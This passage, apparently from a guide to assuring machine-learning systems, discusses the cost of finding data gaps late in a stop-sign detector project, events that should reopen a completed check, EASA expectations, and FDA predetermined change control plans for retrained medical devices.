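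Menzies and colleagues' data also stops at delivery, where Boehm and Basili's ratio of 100 applies, and doesn't account for how severe each fault was. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less. All of them used the same disciplined process, with frequent reviews, and removed 44 per cent of their faults before coding, so the data can't show what happens to a team that skips early checks. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large or high-assurance systems.

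### The cost of a late fault in machine learning

None of this evidence concerns trained models, for which the work of fixing a problem is distributed differently. Suppose the stop-sign team needs 20,000 images from wet nights and has none. Recording them takes 40 hours, and labelling them at a minute each takes 333. If the team notices the gap while planning its data, the total is 373 hours. If it notices only after independent verification, it must also spend perhaps 50 hours retraining and comparing models, and 150 hours driving past another 2,995 signs. That brings the total to 573 hours, about one and a half times as much.

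So the ratio can be small because most of the cost is data that the team needs anyway. It would be much larger in other situations. If the rainy season has ended, the team may have to wait months for rain. Retraining a small detector may take one night on a single computer, while retraining a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars. Good architecture also helps less than in ordinary code, because retraining can alter any of a model's answers and the change can't be confined to a small module. A fault found after release may also have already done harm.

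Early checks can be worthwhile even at the smaller ratio. A two-hour review of the data plan by five people takes ten hours of work. If it has a 20 per cent chance of finding a gap like this one, which would add 200 hours of work later, it saves 40 hours of later work on average.

A review on paper cannot find some faults, such as a wrong cue that the model will learn. The easiest early check for these may be to train a rough model in the first week and see where it fails.

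### What should reopen a completed check?

A completed check covers one version, used in one way, under stated conditions. When something changes, the team should ask which of its reasons for accepting the result no longer hold.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All test results for the old model | Run both models on the same recordings, then test the new one on fresh data |
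| New data from use | Whether the tests resembled real conditions | Measure errors on the new data |
| A new sensor | The data and the test results | Record the same scenes with both sensors |
| A new use | The requirements and the list of hazards | Repeat the hazard analysis |
| An incident | Whichever assumption failed | Find the cause before changing the model |

After retraining, the team can use the comparison on old recordings to screen the new model. If it misses three signs that the old one found, the team can stop there and skip the full test. Even if it misses none, the team still needs to test it on fresh data.

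A new use is easy to overlook when the software stays the same. EASA expects a company to assess the impact of reusing a trained model before building it into another component. If the company buys a ready-made model, it should also analyse any functions it doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them.

After an incident, the team has to decide whether the failure rate still fits the claim and, separately, whether the cause is new. For the first decision, EASA asks companies to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, to avoid arguments later. In the 8,000-approach trial, a detector that misses one sign in 1,000 would miss about eight, and would have a less than 2 per cent chance of missing 15 or more. The team could agree beforehand to reopen the claim if there are 15 misses. A single miss caused by a sticker on a sign is consistent with the claimed rate, but the team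 should still reopen the hazard analysis if stickers aren't on the hazard list.

### Changes agreed in advance

Repeating a regulator's full review after every retraining would discourage companies from improving their products. FDA therefore gives manufacturers the option of submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

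FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan in detail. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, and test and install each update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

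FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can verify and validate, and all of them must stay within the device's intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve performance, taking the same kind of input from a new source, and using the device in a particular subgroup of the patients it already covers.

FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version processes images 20 per cent faster and is statistically equivalent to the original in accuracy, so the company can install it and record the change. Later the company wants to use a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover dose changes, and this one could significantly affect safety or effectiveness,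 so the company must apply again. A listed change that misses its acceptance criteria also falls outside the plan. The company must then work out whether it needs a new application, which it usually does.

The protection is only as good as the test in the protocol. Suppose a plan requires an updated model to find at least 90 per cent of lesions. A model with a true detection rate of 86 per cent would pass a test on 100 lesions about 16 per cent of the time, so a company that retrained often enough would eventually pass by luck. The same model would almost never pass a test on 1,000 lesions. FDA reviewers should therefore check the size of the test set as well as the threshold, and whether each update gets fresh test data.

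The impact assessment should compare each modified version with the original device, not with the previous update, for the same reason that Anthropic's 2025 policy compared each new model with the last fully assessed one.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document that sets out principles for regulators and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain.
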